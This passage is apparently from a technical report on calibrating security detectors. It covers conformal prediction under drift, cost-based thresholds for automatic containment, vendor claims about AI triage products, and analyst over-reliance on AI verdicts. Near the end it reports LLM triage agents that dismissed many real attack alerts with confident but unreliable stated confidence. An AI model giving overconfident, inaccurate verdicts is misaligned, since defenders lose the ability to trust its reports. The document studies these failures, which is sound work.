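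*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) describes temperature scaling as a simpler version of Platt scaling with a single parameter, the temperature, which divides the model's raw outputs. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence. For example, a temperature of 1.5 changes a two-class detector's 0.99 to about 0.96. The six image classifiers in the study needed temperatures from 1.02 to 1.80, so all of them had been overconfident.

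Temperature scaling needs the fewest held-out labels because it fits only one number, but it can't correct for a change in the base rate of attacks. In a two-class detector, no positive temperature can change a probability of 0.50 or move any other probability across 0.50. If attacks fall from half of all events to 0.1%, an event scored at 0.50 should be scored at 0.001, and an event scored at 0.99 should be scored at 0.09.

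Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower attack probability. The team sorts labelled events by score and gives each attack a 1 and each benign event a 0. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the method merges the two and replaces them with their average, repeating this until the values never fall. Six events labelled 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 end up with probabilities of 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1. The method can fit almost any rising curve, but it needs many more labels than the other two methods. In this example, the two highest-scoring events receive a probability of 1 based on only two attacks. Drift makes the probabilities from isotonic regression inaccurate in the same way as those from Platt scaling, and the team has no single number to adjust afterwards. It can still apply the odds formula to the output as long as no probability is exactly 0 or 1.

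Base-rate correction applies the odds formula and needs only the old and new base rates, not labels for individual events, but the new base rate is hard to estimate. If analysts checked 10,000 random events in the running example, they would expect to find ten attacks. Finding ten would give a 95% interval for the base rate of about 0.05% to 0.18%. At 80 events a day, the checking would take one analyst 125 working days.

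A cheaper estimate uses the share of events that the detector flags, q, with its known recall R and false-positive rate F:

estimated base rate = (q − F) / (R − F)

In the running example, q is about 0.195%, R is 95% and F is 0.1%, which gives the correct base rate of 0.1%. But suppose the detector has decayed, as described earlier, to a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.3%. It now flags 0.37% of events, and a team still using the old rates would estimate a base rate of 0.28%, almost three times the real one. The team would then raise every attack probability, even though the share of alarms that were real attacks had fallen from 49% to 19%.

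The remaining option is to refit one of these corrections regularly on fresh labels. This can correct for all three kinds of drift if the labels are accurate and come from events chosen at random, or with known probabilities that the team can adjust for. Labels from active learning don't meet this condition without correction. Herzog and colleagues point out that apps chosen because the model was unsure about them are not a representative sample for estimating its performance on the predictions it accepts. Labels from investigated alarms can repair the probabilities of alarms but give no information about dismissed events. Recalibration is also delayed by the wait for labels. If they take a month, the probabilities reflect last month's traffic, and a week-long campaign can end before the correction is made.

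### How the repairs perform under shift

Recent comparisons of these methods under changing conditions come mostly from image classification. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, report the expected calibration error of ordinary neural networks on shifted images, with and without temperature scaling:

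| Test images | Without | With temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted photos, 10 classes (CIFAR-10-C) | 23.5% | 17.2% |
| Distorted photos, 100 classes (CIFAR-100-C) | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Distorted photos, 200 classes (Tiny-ImageNet-C) | 25.8% | 36.2% |
| Tissue samples from other hospitals | 12.2% | 6.2% |
| Wildlife photos from other cameras | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| Satellite images from other places or times | 41.9% | 5.7% |

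Temperature scaling helped in five of the six cases and did harm in the other (third row). It also raised the error of some networks whose training had already reduced their overconfidence. On the distorted 10-class photos, the error of one such network rose from 14.8% to 17.8%.

Dong and colleagues found a case in which temperature scaling hardly helped. They trained a small network on two collections of handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Temperature scaling reduced its calibration error only from 61.9% to 61.3%. Their own method, which also uses unlabelled images of the new kind, trains the network so that old and new images with the same confidence have the same estimated chance of being correct. It reduced the error to 21.5%. With labels for the house numbers, the error fell to 1.0%. That last result is an ideal case, but it shows that a team can gain much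 more from labels for the new conditions than from a more sophisticated correction fitted to the old ones.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight image tasks, several of them medical, and also found that correction methods designed for shifted data were not consistently better than simple ones such as temperature scaling. Adding unrelated images of surface textures to the calibration data, at about a tenth of its size, improved calibration on shifted images whichever correction they used. On several tasks, however, it worsened calibration on ordinary images. Nobody has established what kind of data would serve the same purpose for network traffic.

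Averaging several models was also effective. On shifted data, calibrating each model before averaging worked best, and here the texture pictures often made results worse. Of these findings, the benefit of averaging seems the most likely to carry over to a network detector, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to images. But none of the three studies includes an adversary or tests classes as rare as network attacks.

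### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead gives each event a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. With two classes, the set can contain "attack", "benign", both or neither. A team can send every event with both labels or neither to an analyst.

In the basic method, the team first chooses a score for how badly a label fits an event, such as one minus the probability the model gives to that label. It then calculates this score for the true label of each of n calibration events and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The detector then assigns each new event every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

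With 99 calibration events and α at 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.35, a label enters the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.65. An event with an attack probability of 0.80 gets the set "attack", and an event at 0.50 gets an empty set. With a worse model, the 90th score might have been 0.70, so labels would need a probability of only 0.30 and the event at 0.50 would get both labels.

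The prediction set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds for any model, however poor, if the calibration events and the new event are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change how probable the data are. Independent events from a stable source meet this condition. Under drift, the newest event differs systematically from the older ones, so the guarantee no longer holds.

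Even without drift, the guarantee is weak when attacks are rare because it is an average over all events. In the running example, labelling everything "benign" would meet a 99% target and miss every attack. Dabah and Tirer saw a milder form of this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The simplest conformal method met a 90% target overall but missed it by an average of 23 percentage points in the 5% of classes where it was furthest off.

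The usual remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each class. The guarantee then holds separately for attacks and benign events. It also still holds if only the base rate changes, because each threshold depends only on data from its own class. Blocking an event is still not safe, because with α at 5%, the prediction sets for up to 4,995 of the running example's 99,900 daily benign events could omit "benign", while only 100 attacks occur each day. Lowering α to 0.1% for benign events would reduce the number of benign events affected to about 100 a day, but requires at least 999 benign calibration events.

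Calibrating the probabilities first does not always change the prediction sets. For a detector with two classes and the simple misfit score above, temperature scaling changes the scores but not their order, so each event gets the same set. Temperature scaling does affect the sets from other conformal methods, which add up the probabilities of the most likely classes. On one 100-class image task, Dabah and Tirer found that it increased the average set size for one such method from 5.3 to 9.1 labels, though it made coverage more even between classes.

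Some versions try to cope with drift. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021, which adjusts the permitted error rate after every event:

next α = current α + γ × (target α − error)

The error is 1 if the last set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a target of 5% and γ at 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.0095, which makes the sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The long-run error rate then approaches the target even if the data drift. However, the method needs the true label after each event, and security teams usually don't label the events they dismiss. The long-run average can also meet the target while the detector misses a short burst of attacks.

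### Rejecting doubtful predictions

Security researchers have used conformal ideas more to decide which predictions to distrust than to produce sets of labels. Transcendent, which Barbero and colleagues presented in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, compares each new example with labelled calibration examples of the predicted class. The prediction's credibility is the share of those calibration examples that fit the class no better than the new one. For example, if a model classes an app as benign and only 12 of 400 known benign apps look at least as odd, the prediction's credibility is about 3%. Transcendent rejects predictions whose credibility is below a threshold for their class. *Transcending TRANSCEND* sets these thresholds on labelled data to maximise F1 on accepted predictions while rejecting fewer than 15%.

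CADE, another system for spotting drift, learns a representation in which items of the same class lie close together. It then finds the centre of each class and calculates how far a new item lies from the nearest centre compared with the usual spread. A large distance marks the item as drifted. CADE is based on the assumption that errors mostly lie far from the centres.

Both systems depend on how well they rank errors, which recalibration does little to improve. It therefore matters whether the ranking stays accurate under drift.

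### Thirty months of Android malware

Herzog and colleagues tested this with their AURORA framework. The October 2026 version of their study covers ten Android malware classifiers, from linear models to neural networks designed for drift, and four configurations of Transcendent. They computed confidence in two ways each for CADE and another system, HCC, for a total of sixteen confidence functions.

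Their main dataset, Hypercube, contains 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, with about nine benign apps for each malicious one. They trained each classifier on the 2021 apps, used the first half of 2022 to set the initial rejection thresholds, and tested on the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Every month, each classifier received correct labels for 400 apps, chosen because its predictions for them had low confidence, and updated itself. The table gives averages over five runs. A point is 0.01 of F1, and failure AUROC is the chance that a wrong prediction has lower confidence than a right one.

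| Confidence function | F1 | Change in F1 per month (points) | Errors among the 400 least certain apps | Effect of abstention on F1 (points) | Failure AUROC, first to last six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 0.435 | −0.93 | 30.6% | +0.1 | 0.74 to 0.62 |
| RAMDA | 0.415 | −0.89 | 30.1% | −7.3 | 0.62 to 0.62 |
| HCC, class probability | 0.391 | −1.04 | 27.4% | −13.3 | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| HCC, comparison with neighbours | 0.391 | −1.04 | 17.2% | +4.1 | 0.62 to 0.48 |
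| DeepDrebin | 0.385 | −1.23 | 30.3% | −7.4 | 0.72 to 0.65 |
| CADE, distance | 0.383 | −0.81 | 18.0% | +4.2 | 0.56 to 0.51 |
| CADE, class probability | 0.383 | −0.81 | 21.4% | −35.5 | 0.54 to 0.59 |
| TIF | 0.383 | −1.20 | 27.5% | −18.1 | 0.62 to 0.63 |
| Random forest | 0.378 | −0.82 | 29.6% | −13.0 | 0.72 to 0.64 |
| Drebin | 0.304 | −1.32 | 29.7% | −7.3 | 0.67 to 0.65 |
| MalCertain | 0.297 | −1.33 | 28.4% | −5.0 | 0.67 to 0.64 |
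| SecSVM | 0.268 | −1.61 | 27.4% | −4.3 | 0.64 to 0.62 |
| Transcendent on DeepDrebin, five-fold | 0.384 | −1.33 | 26.7% | +7.0 | 0.71 to 0.61 |
| Transcendent on DeepDrebin, one-fold | 0.377 | −1.23 | 25.3% | +6.4 | 0.71 to 0.59 |
| Transcendent on Drebin, five-fold | 0.322 | −1.33 | 27.2% | +6.1 | 0.66 to 0.63 |
| Transcendent on Drebin, one-fold | 0.315 | −1.34 | 27.2% | +6.0 | 0.66 to 0.63 |

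Even with 400 correct labels each month, every method lost between 0.81 and 1.61 points of F1 a month, or 10 to 19 points a year. With 50, 100 or 200 labels a month, the losses were similar and F1 was mostly lower. Adding Transcendent to a classifier did not slow the decline.

The fourth column is more troubling for a team that relies on human review. The 400 least certain apps made up 11.7% of a month's arrivals on average, so 400 apps chosen at random would have contained about 11.7% of the errors. Every confidence function did better than that, but even with the best, DRMD, an analyst who had time to review only 400 apps would have missed nearly 70% of the month's errors.

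CADE's distance score did badly on this dataset because the predictions it rated most confident were wrong unusually often. The score indicates the greatest confidence for apps closest to a class centre, but among the closest 1%, 16.8% of predictions were wrong, about twice the typical error rate of 8.1%. This was presumably because much of the new malware resembled known benign apps.

Herzog and colleagues also simulated abstention. At the start of each month they set a threshold that would have referred 400 apps a month over the previous six months, then measured F1 on the remaining predictions. F1 fell for nine of the sixteen confidence functions, which happens when too many of the referred predictions are correct detections. Suppose a detector correctly flags 60 malicious apps, misses 40 and raises 40 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.60. It then refers 30 of the correct detections and 10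 of the errors to analysts. The remaining predictions contain 30 correct detections and 70 errors, so F1 drops to 0.46.

The lower figure means that the detector's remaining automatic decisions were worse by this measure than before. It doesn't mean that abstention made the whole system less safe, because the analysts would probably confirm those 30 detections, although Herzog and colleagues say they did not measure the result after review. The largest loss, 35.5 points for CADE with class probabilities, is unreliable. Many apps had identical scores, so the threshold missed its target by a wide margin, and some months had too few accepted apps to count.

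The choice of confidence function mattered even when the predictions were identical. For HCC, abstention produced a loss of 13.3 points with one function and a gain of 4.1 with another, which compared an app with its nearest neighbours in the training data. But the second function found far fewer of the errors, and by the last six months its failure AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than chance. Thirteen of the sixteen functions became worse at ranking errors over time. The Transcendent configurations benefited most from abstention, but their rankings worsened faster than those of the classifiers they were built on.

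Analysts' workload also drifted from its target, even though the threshold was reset every month. Thirteen functions referred fewer apps than planned, while CADE with class probabilities referred 23.6% of arrivals, about twice the quota.

### Datasets where accuracy held up

The steady decline did not appear everywhere. Herzog and colleagues ran five of the systems, Drebin, DeepDrebin, HCC, CADE and Transcendent, on three older Android datasets:

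- On APIGraph, F1 changed by no more than 0.12 points a month in either direction, and the best method scored about 0.93 with 400 labels.
- On AndroZoo, F1 rose for almost every method.
- On the dataset published with Transcendent, the monthly change ranged from a loss of 0.55 points to a gain of 0.14.

Abstention was also more useful on these datasets. It raised F1 on accepted predictions for DeepDrebin and all four Transcendent configurations on each dataset, whatever the number of labels.

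However, a stable or rising F1 did not guarantee reliable confidence. With 50 labels a month on AndroZoo, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month while its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46, meaning its confidence no longer separated right predictions from wrong ones. A team watching only F1 would have concluded that the detector was improving and might have given it more autonomy.

Herzog and colleagues list several limits. The main comparison uses one version of one dataset, and the classifiers follow different update procedures, including adapted versions of HCC and CADE. The Transcendent configurations use Transcendent's credibility score but not its method for setting thresholds. Labels arrive immediately and are always correct, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The results describe these runs and do not establish that one method is statistically better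 than another. The data consist entirely of Android apps described by Drebin's features, so the rates of decline should not be applied to network traffic. The gap between detection and error ranking is more likely to carry over, because a classifier can have a high F1 and still be confident in its remaining errors.

### When the sender changes the traffic

Attackers can deliberately break exchangeability. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, tested conformal prediction on network traffic after randomly altering features that a sender can influence. The changes stayed within set limits and kept related values in each record consistent. The detectors were language models trained to sort flows into five classes, and the target was for the prediction set to include the right label 95% of the time.

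The table shows how often the sets contained the right label after the smaller of two alterations. The reweighting method gives more weight to calibration events that resemble the new traffic. The last column shows the results when Li calibrated on traffic altered in the same way as the test traffic.

| Traffic collection | Calibrated on unaltered traffic | Reweighted | Calibrated on altered traffic |
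|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39% | 39% | 95% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9% | 51% | 97% |

Ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target on all three datasets, and reweighting did not make up for a lack of suitable calibration data. Reweighting was also unstable on RT-IoT2022, where three runs with the larger alteration gave 16%, 73% and 64%.

Calibrating on altered traffic restored the guarantee, but the resulting sets were often too large to be useful. On CIC-IDS-2018, the average set contained 4.2 of the five possible labels, because the model could no longer tell the classes apart and the conformal method could only reach 95% coverage by including nearly every label. On HIKARI-2021, where the right label stayed among the model's first two choices, most sets still contained a single label. Like recalibration, the method corrected the stated uncertainty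 without recovering information the model had lost.

The restored guarantee also assumes that the team knows how the traffic will be altered. When Li chose alterations by repeatedly checking the detector's scores, coverage on CIC-IDS-2018 fell to about 87% for one language model and between 76% and 79% for another. An attacker who also targeted the conformal threshold might do more damage, but Li did not test this.

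Li's last remedy was to remove every feature that the sender could change, along with any feature calculated from one. On RT-IoT2022, none of the tested attacks then affected the detector's input, so coverage did not change. Accuracy on unaltered traffic fell from over 99% to between 86% and 92%. The protection covers only the kinds of change that Li allowed for, and the procedure for finding dependent features could miss some that its trials did not trigger.

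These experiments have limits that matter for a working detector. Each run used only 300 calibration and 300 test flows, and the altered records need not correspond to packets that anyone could send. Li also altered all the test flows, whereas a real attacker controls mostly the attack flows. If 0.1% of flows are attacks, an attacker who made every attack's prediction set miss the correct label would lower overall coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points. A team that monitored only overall coverage would see almost no change, so it has to track coverage for attacks separately, using confirmed and seeded attacks.

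## Deciding when a detector may act alone

A team deciding whether to let its detector isolate a machine needs to consider how much harm each mistake would do as well as the probability of an attack, even if that probability is perfectly calibrated. A 10% chance of an attack may justify making a user sign in again, but probably not shutting down a hospital's patient record system.

### From costs to thresholds

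Suppose that isolating a machine by mistake costs 2,000 in lost work, that missing an attack costs 50,000, and that correct decisions cost nothing. For an event with attack probability p, isolation has an expected cost of 2,000 × (1 − p), and ignoring the event has an expected cost of 50,000 × p. The two are equal when

p = 2,000 / (2,000 + 50,000) = 3.8%

A detector with only these two choices should isolate the machine at any probability above this threshold. The threshold is low because a missed attack costs 25 times as much as a wrong isolation.

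Most teams can also refer the event to an analyst. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces the standard rule for when to abstain in this way to Chow, who published it in 1970. If every error has a loss of 1 and every abstention has a loss of λ, a classifier should abstain whenever its confidence is below 1 − λ. With λ at 0.1, it abstains below 90%. This form of the rule treats both kinds of error alike, but the same reasoning works with unequal losses. The team compares the choices and picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

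We assume that a review costs 50 in analyst time, plus 5,000 if the event is an attack, because the attack spreads while the event waits in the queue. We also assume for now that the analyst always reaches the right verdict.

| True attack probability | Ignore | Refer | Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 25 | 53 | 1,999 |
| 1% | 500 | 100 | 1,980 |
| 9% | 4,500 | 500 | 1,820 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 2,550 | 1,000 |
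| 90% | 45,000 | 4,550 | 200 |

With w as the cost of a wrong action, m of a missed attack, r of a review and d of the delay, the thresholds are

refer above r / (m − d), and act above (w − r) / (w + d)

Here the two thresholds are 50 / 45,000, or about 0.11%, and 1,950 / 7,000, or about 28%. The detector should ignore events below 0.11%, refer those in between and isolate machines above 28%.

The best policy can change as a detector decays, even if the cost of each mistake, review and delay stays the same. The running example raises about 195 alarms a day, of which 95 are real attacks. Isolating every flagged machine costs about 200,000 a day in mistakes, while reviewing every alarm first costs about 485,000, nearly all of it from delay. After the decay described earlier, the detector raises 370 alarms a day, of which only 70 are attacks. Reviewing every alarm is now the cheaper policy,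 at about 369,000 a day compared with 600,000 for isolating every machine.

### What a wrong probability costs

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) argues that confidence scores on security alerts are usually miscalibrated and unconnected to the cost of decisions. Suppose a detector gives an event a 90% probability of being an attack when the true figure is 9%, a gap similar to the fall from 99% to 9% in the previous section. Under the worked costs, isolation appears to cost 200 and review 4,550, so the detector isolates the machine. The true expected costs are 1,820 for isolation and 500 for review, so each such decision wastes 1,320 on average.

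Understating a probability can cost more than overstating it. If the stated probability is 0.05% and the true one is 5%, ignoring the event costs 2,500, while reviewing it would have cost 300.

An error in a detector's estimated probability of attack matters only if it moves an event across a threshold. If the detector estimates 95% when the true probability is 40%, it still correctly isolates the machine, because both values are above the threshold for isolation. The lower threshold is easy to cross by mistake. The labelling error discussed earlier, in which one benign event in a thousand is marked as an attack, is enough to raise an event's estimate from 0.02% to 0.12% and send it to an analyst.

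### Different limits for different actions

A single threshold for all automatic actions makes little sense because w differs so much between them. The other costs in the table are the same as before.

| Action | Cost if wrong | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Make a user sign in again | 100 | 1% |
| Isolate a workstation | 2,000 | 28% |
| Isolate a payment server | 100,000 | 95% |

A server that is expensive to cut off is usually also expensive to lose to an attack. If a missed attack on the payment server costs 500,000 and the delay costs 50,000, the threshold drops from 95% to 67%. Teams that exempt their most important servers from automatic action are in effect setting the threshold at 100%, which is right only if a wrong shutdown is far worse than an attack that spreads.

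Reversibility matters because it can shorten the disruption. If an isolated workstation costs 500 an hour, the figure of 2,000 assumes that somebody releases it after four hours. A workstation isolated on Friday evening and released 60 hours later costs 30,000, and the threshold for isolating it should have been 86%. An automatic release after four hours would have kept the threshold at 28%.

Mild actions may not stop the attack. If an attacker who has to sign in again still does 3,000 of damage on average, the threshold for that action rises from 1% to 2.4%.

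These thresholds also treat each decision separately. Isolating one call-centre workstation by mistake is a nuisance, but the call centre has to close if the detector isolates all 200. A team therefore needs to cap how many machines or accounts of each kind the detector may cut off within an hour. Once the detector reaches that cap, a person has to approve any further isolation.

### Why dismissals need a limit of their own

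In the running example, dismissed events have an average attack probability of about 0.005%, far below the 0.11% at which review would pay for itself. Yet the five attacks among them cost 250,000 a day, more than the 200,000 cost of isolating every flagged machine. Lowering the threshold would not help, because reviewing all 99,805 dismissed events would cost about 5 million.

The per-event rule also relies on the attack probability, which is too low when a detector confidently dismisses an attack. Users phone the help desk when their machines are wrongly cut off, but a missed attack goes unreported because nobody notices it.

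The team should limit the share of attacks that the detector may dismiss, for example to 5%, and measure that share with seeded attacks and an audit sample. The limit has to apply to each important type of attack separately, because an overall 5% could include every case of data theft. If the detector exceeds the limit for one type, the team should stop letting it close alerts of that type.

### When analysts cannot keep up

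The referral band is only useful if somebody reads the referrals. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a survey in which the average organisation had seven people to deal with 4,330 alerts a day, and they investigated 37% of them. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches for attacks.) In another survey, covered in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, 55% of alerts were never investigated. Crogl sponsored the first survey and Dropzone AI ran the second, and both companies sell AI that investigates alerts.

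When analysts are scarce, a review costs more than the time it takes because it displaces another review. If this raises the effective cost of a review from 50 to 500, the referral band shrinks from 0.11–28% to 1.1–21%. A growing queue also narrows the band, because it delays reviews. If the delay cost rises from 5,000 to 20,000, the original band shrinks to 0.17–9%. In both cases the detector should ignore more events and isolate more machines without asking, which is uncomfortable for a team that sees understaffing as a reason for caution.

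The costs also determine which events to review first. Review saves the most, about 1,680 per event, at an attack probability of 3.8%, where ignoring the event and isolating the machine have the same expected cost. Uncertainty sampling, which picks events near 50%, may be a good way to choose training examples, but with these costs, reviewing an event at 50% costs 1,550 more than isolating the machine without review.

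### What products do in 2026

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, works out which assets the attacker controls, and contains them. According to Microsoft, it can disable an account, block a device's traffic or, in preview, isolate a device from nearly everything except security services. Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually. Customers can undo any action and exclude particular users, devices and addresses, although Microsoft advises against exclusions. Device isolation applies only to workstations and ends after a set period, which fits the argument about reversible actions.

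Microsoft's documentation uses "confidence" to mean the detector's precision, which it puts at 99% or higher for containment. Microsoft's *The agentic SOC* claims a "99.99% confidence rating" and says the system contains tens of thousands of attacks a month. At 20,000 containments a month, 99% precision would allow 200 mistakes and 99.99% would allow two. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference in either place.

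An average of 99% could also hide weak decisions near the threshold. For example, 980 isolations that were certain to be correct and 20 that had a 50% chance of being correct would average 99%. Microsoft does not publish recall alongside these figures, the number of cases behind them, or how often customers reversed an action.

SentinelOne says its AI investigator, Purple AI, examines threats that cross a defined threshold and reaches a verdict, which can trigger a response or prompt an analyst, depending on how much autonomy the customer has allowed. In August, SentinelOne announced that Purple AI runs more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, nearly three times as many alerts as analysts reach by hand (Help Net Security, *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*). SentinelOne did not give the threshold or the share of verdicts that were wrong.

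Blackpoint's agent contains compromised Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. The company claims it does this in less than two minutes on average and 21 seconds at best, according to Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks*. Blackpoint trained the agent partly on years of its own analysts' decisions, so it may have learned their mistakes too. The announcement doesn't include the rate of wrongly contained accounts, which a customer would need to compare with w.

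Customers may use AI security tools very differently from how vendors describe them. Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud and Oliver Rochford of Aunoo AI drew on more than 30 vendor briefings and interviews with practitioners for a report covered in Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven't reached* (2026). They found that most deployments were limited to lower-risk work such as summarising investigations, while analysts kept the authority to decide.

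### Agreeing with analysts 99.7% of the time

Stellar Cyber claims that over 124 days of customer trials, its Auto Triage software evaluated 138,475 alerts and reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*. The company says the software closed 64% of those alerts as false positives and escalated 15%, and that the full methodology is available.

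The counts don't fit that description. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* reports 8,047 closures and 1,875 escalations, and describes the closures as 64% of the verdicts issued. The closures are only 5.8% of the 138,475 alerts. Both counts fit a total of roughly 12,500 verdicts, about a tenth of the alerts. Stellar Cyber's own heading, "64% of False Positives closed", would be a third measure.

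The denominator affects how reassuring 99.7% is. A 0.3% disagreement rate would mean about 38 cases out of 12,500 verdicts, or about 415 out of 138,475. In the worst case, every disagreement was a real attack that the software closed. If all 1,875 escalations were also real attacks, the software missed 2% of attacks using the smaller denominator and 18% using the larger one.

Agreement is also a weak measure of correctness. Software and analysts can share mistakes, as a detector and its labels can, and analysts who saw the software's verdict before judging may have just accepted it. When attacks are rare, high agreement is as easy to reach as high accuracy. A more useful trial would have analysts judge a random sample of closures without seeing the software's verdict, and would report how many were attacks. Stellar Cyber itself keeps a human review step, which its spokesperson called "the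 playbook for the foreseeable future".

### What analysts do with an AI's verdict

Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга*, a Russian article on AI investigators, that when an AI told analysts "safe", they missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without it. The numbers match those from a randomised trial at Microsoft, which is probably the original source.

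Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Of these analysts, 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the verdict and reasoning of Microsoft's phishing agent, and Bono told them that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. A third group got the emails in the agent's order but knew nothing about the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono falsified two verdicts in each queue, marking one malicious email "not malicious" and one harmless email "malicious".

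Of the analysts who saw the false "not malicious" verdict, 46% missed the attack, compared with 17% of the group without AI. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the comparison is based on about 26 people who missed the attack with AI and nine who missed it without. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 to 46 percentage points. The order of the emails may also have contributed, because the group with AI saw the disguised attack late in the queue, among harmless emails, while the group without AI saw the emails in random order. Bono doesn't report how the third group did on these emails, which would have separated the effect of the verdict from that of the order.

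False "malicious" verdicts influenced analysts much less. Analysts with AI wrongly confirmed 54% of them, while analysts without it called 48% of the same emails malicious, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing the verdict also helped analysts when the agent correctly classified harmless emails. They classified 86% of these emails correctly with AI and 65% without it.

Bono concludes that the agent should close emails it considers harmless without showing them to anyone, since analysts mostly agree with it. He calculates that analysts would then find between 3.1 and 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But the analysts who saw the false verdict still caught 54% of the disguised attacks, all of which automatic closure would miss. Analysts in the trial who had never seen a verdict caught 83%, which suggests hiding the verdict from analysts who check closures.

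Other research mostly finds smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and in 38 of 560 AI-assisted assessments (7%) they replaced a correct judgement with wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that military cadets followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. A review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found much weaker over-reliance when experts did realistic tasks from their own work. Bono's analysts were experts on a realistic task and still missed far more attacks, perhaps because the pay rewarded speed and accepting a "safe" verdict takes no effort. The explanation about effort is consistent with an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International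 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which participants corrected the AI's mistakes less often when correcting them took extra work.

Analysts may not notice the problem in themselves. In a survey by the security company Swimlane, 92% of 500 security professionals were confident they could spot a wrong or incomplete AI recommendation (*AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*, Infosecurity Magazine).

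The trial also showed that reviewers make mistakes. Even without AI, its analysts missed 17% of the disguised attacks and called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious. If reviewers in the worked example had those error rates, and a wrong verdict did as much harm as a wrong automatic decision, review would be worthwhile only for attack probabilities between about 2% and 9%, instead of between 0.11% and 28%. These thresholds are only an illustration, because judging emails in a paid experiment differs from deciding whether to isolate a workstation. But a team that measures its detector's errors and assumes that its analysts make none will send them too many cases.

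### Whether language-model agents know when they are wrong

Several of these products now use large language models to investigate alerts, and such a model can output a confidence level with its verdict. There seem to be no published measurements of whether that confidence is calibrated for alert triage, although there is good evidence on how often the verdicts are wrong.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts to investigate, of which 225 came from an attack. The agents could search the surrounding records before dismissing or escalating an alert. The five common designs, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, dismissed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

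Many of these errors followed searches that found nothing. One design, which chooses each search after seeing the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, and 30% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to check its own verdict introduced more errors than it fixed. One self-checking design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

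Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than the other designs do. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, escalated 18.4% of all alerts, and cost about $0.11 per alert.

By the worked costs, AIDA still made too many errors in this test to dismiss alerts unsupervised. Of the 1,017 alerts it dismissed, seven (0.7%) were attacks, about six times the 0.11% limit. The same error rates would meet the limit if attacks made up less than about 3% of alerts instead of 18%. The test was also narrow. Two kinds of website scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and AIDA missed all three alerts for another kind of scan. Performance also depended heavily on the model. On a subset of the alerts, AIDA's F1 was 0.95 with one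 small open model and 0.10 with another.

There is little reason to trust the confidence values. In an example from Tsegai and colleagues, the first agent classified a harmless series of logins as an attack with a confidence of 0.95, and the third agent overruled it. They designed the third agent to judge the evidence instead of using these values as thresholds. The second agent's rating of its own challenge did not flag any of AIDA's 19 final errors. The rating was at least 0.8 in all 31 cases where the third agent overturned the proposed verdict, and at most 0.2 in the other 1,216. All 31 reversals were correct, so all 19 errors were among the cases rated 0.2 or lower.

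Research on related tasks also gives little reason to trust a language model's stated confidence. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with test results, using expected calibration error, the Brier score and the average gap between confidence and success. Where stated confidence was 0.8 or more, the code was secure far less often than that confidence implied. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures the success rate among the 10% and 25% of steps with the highest confidence, a test that would also suit triage agents. A team would run it separately on dismissed and escalated alerts. Until somebody does, a language model's stated confidence should not be used as p in any of the formulas above.

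### Speed, review, or both

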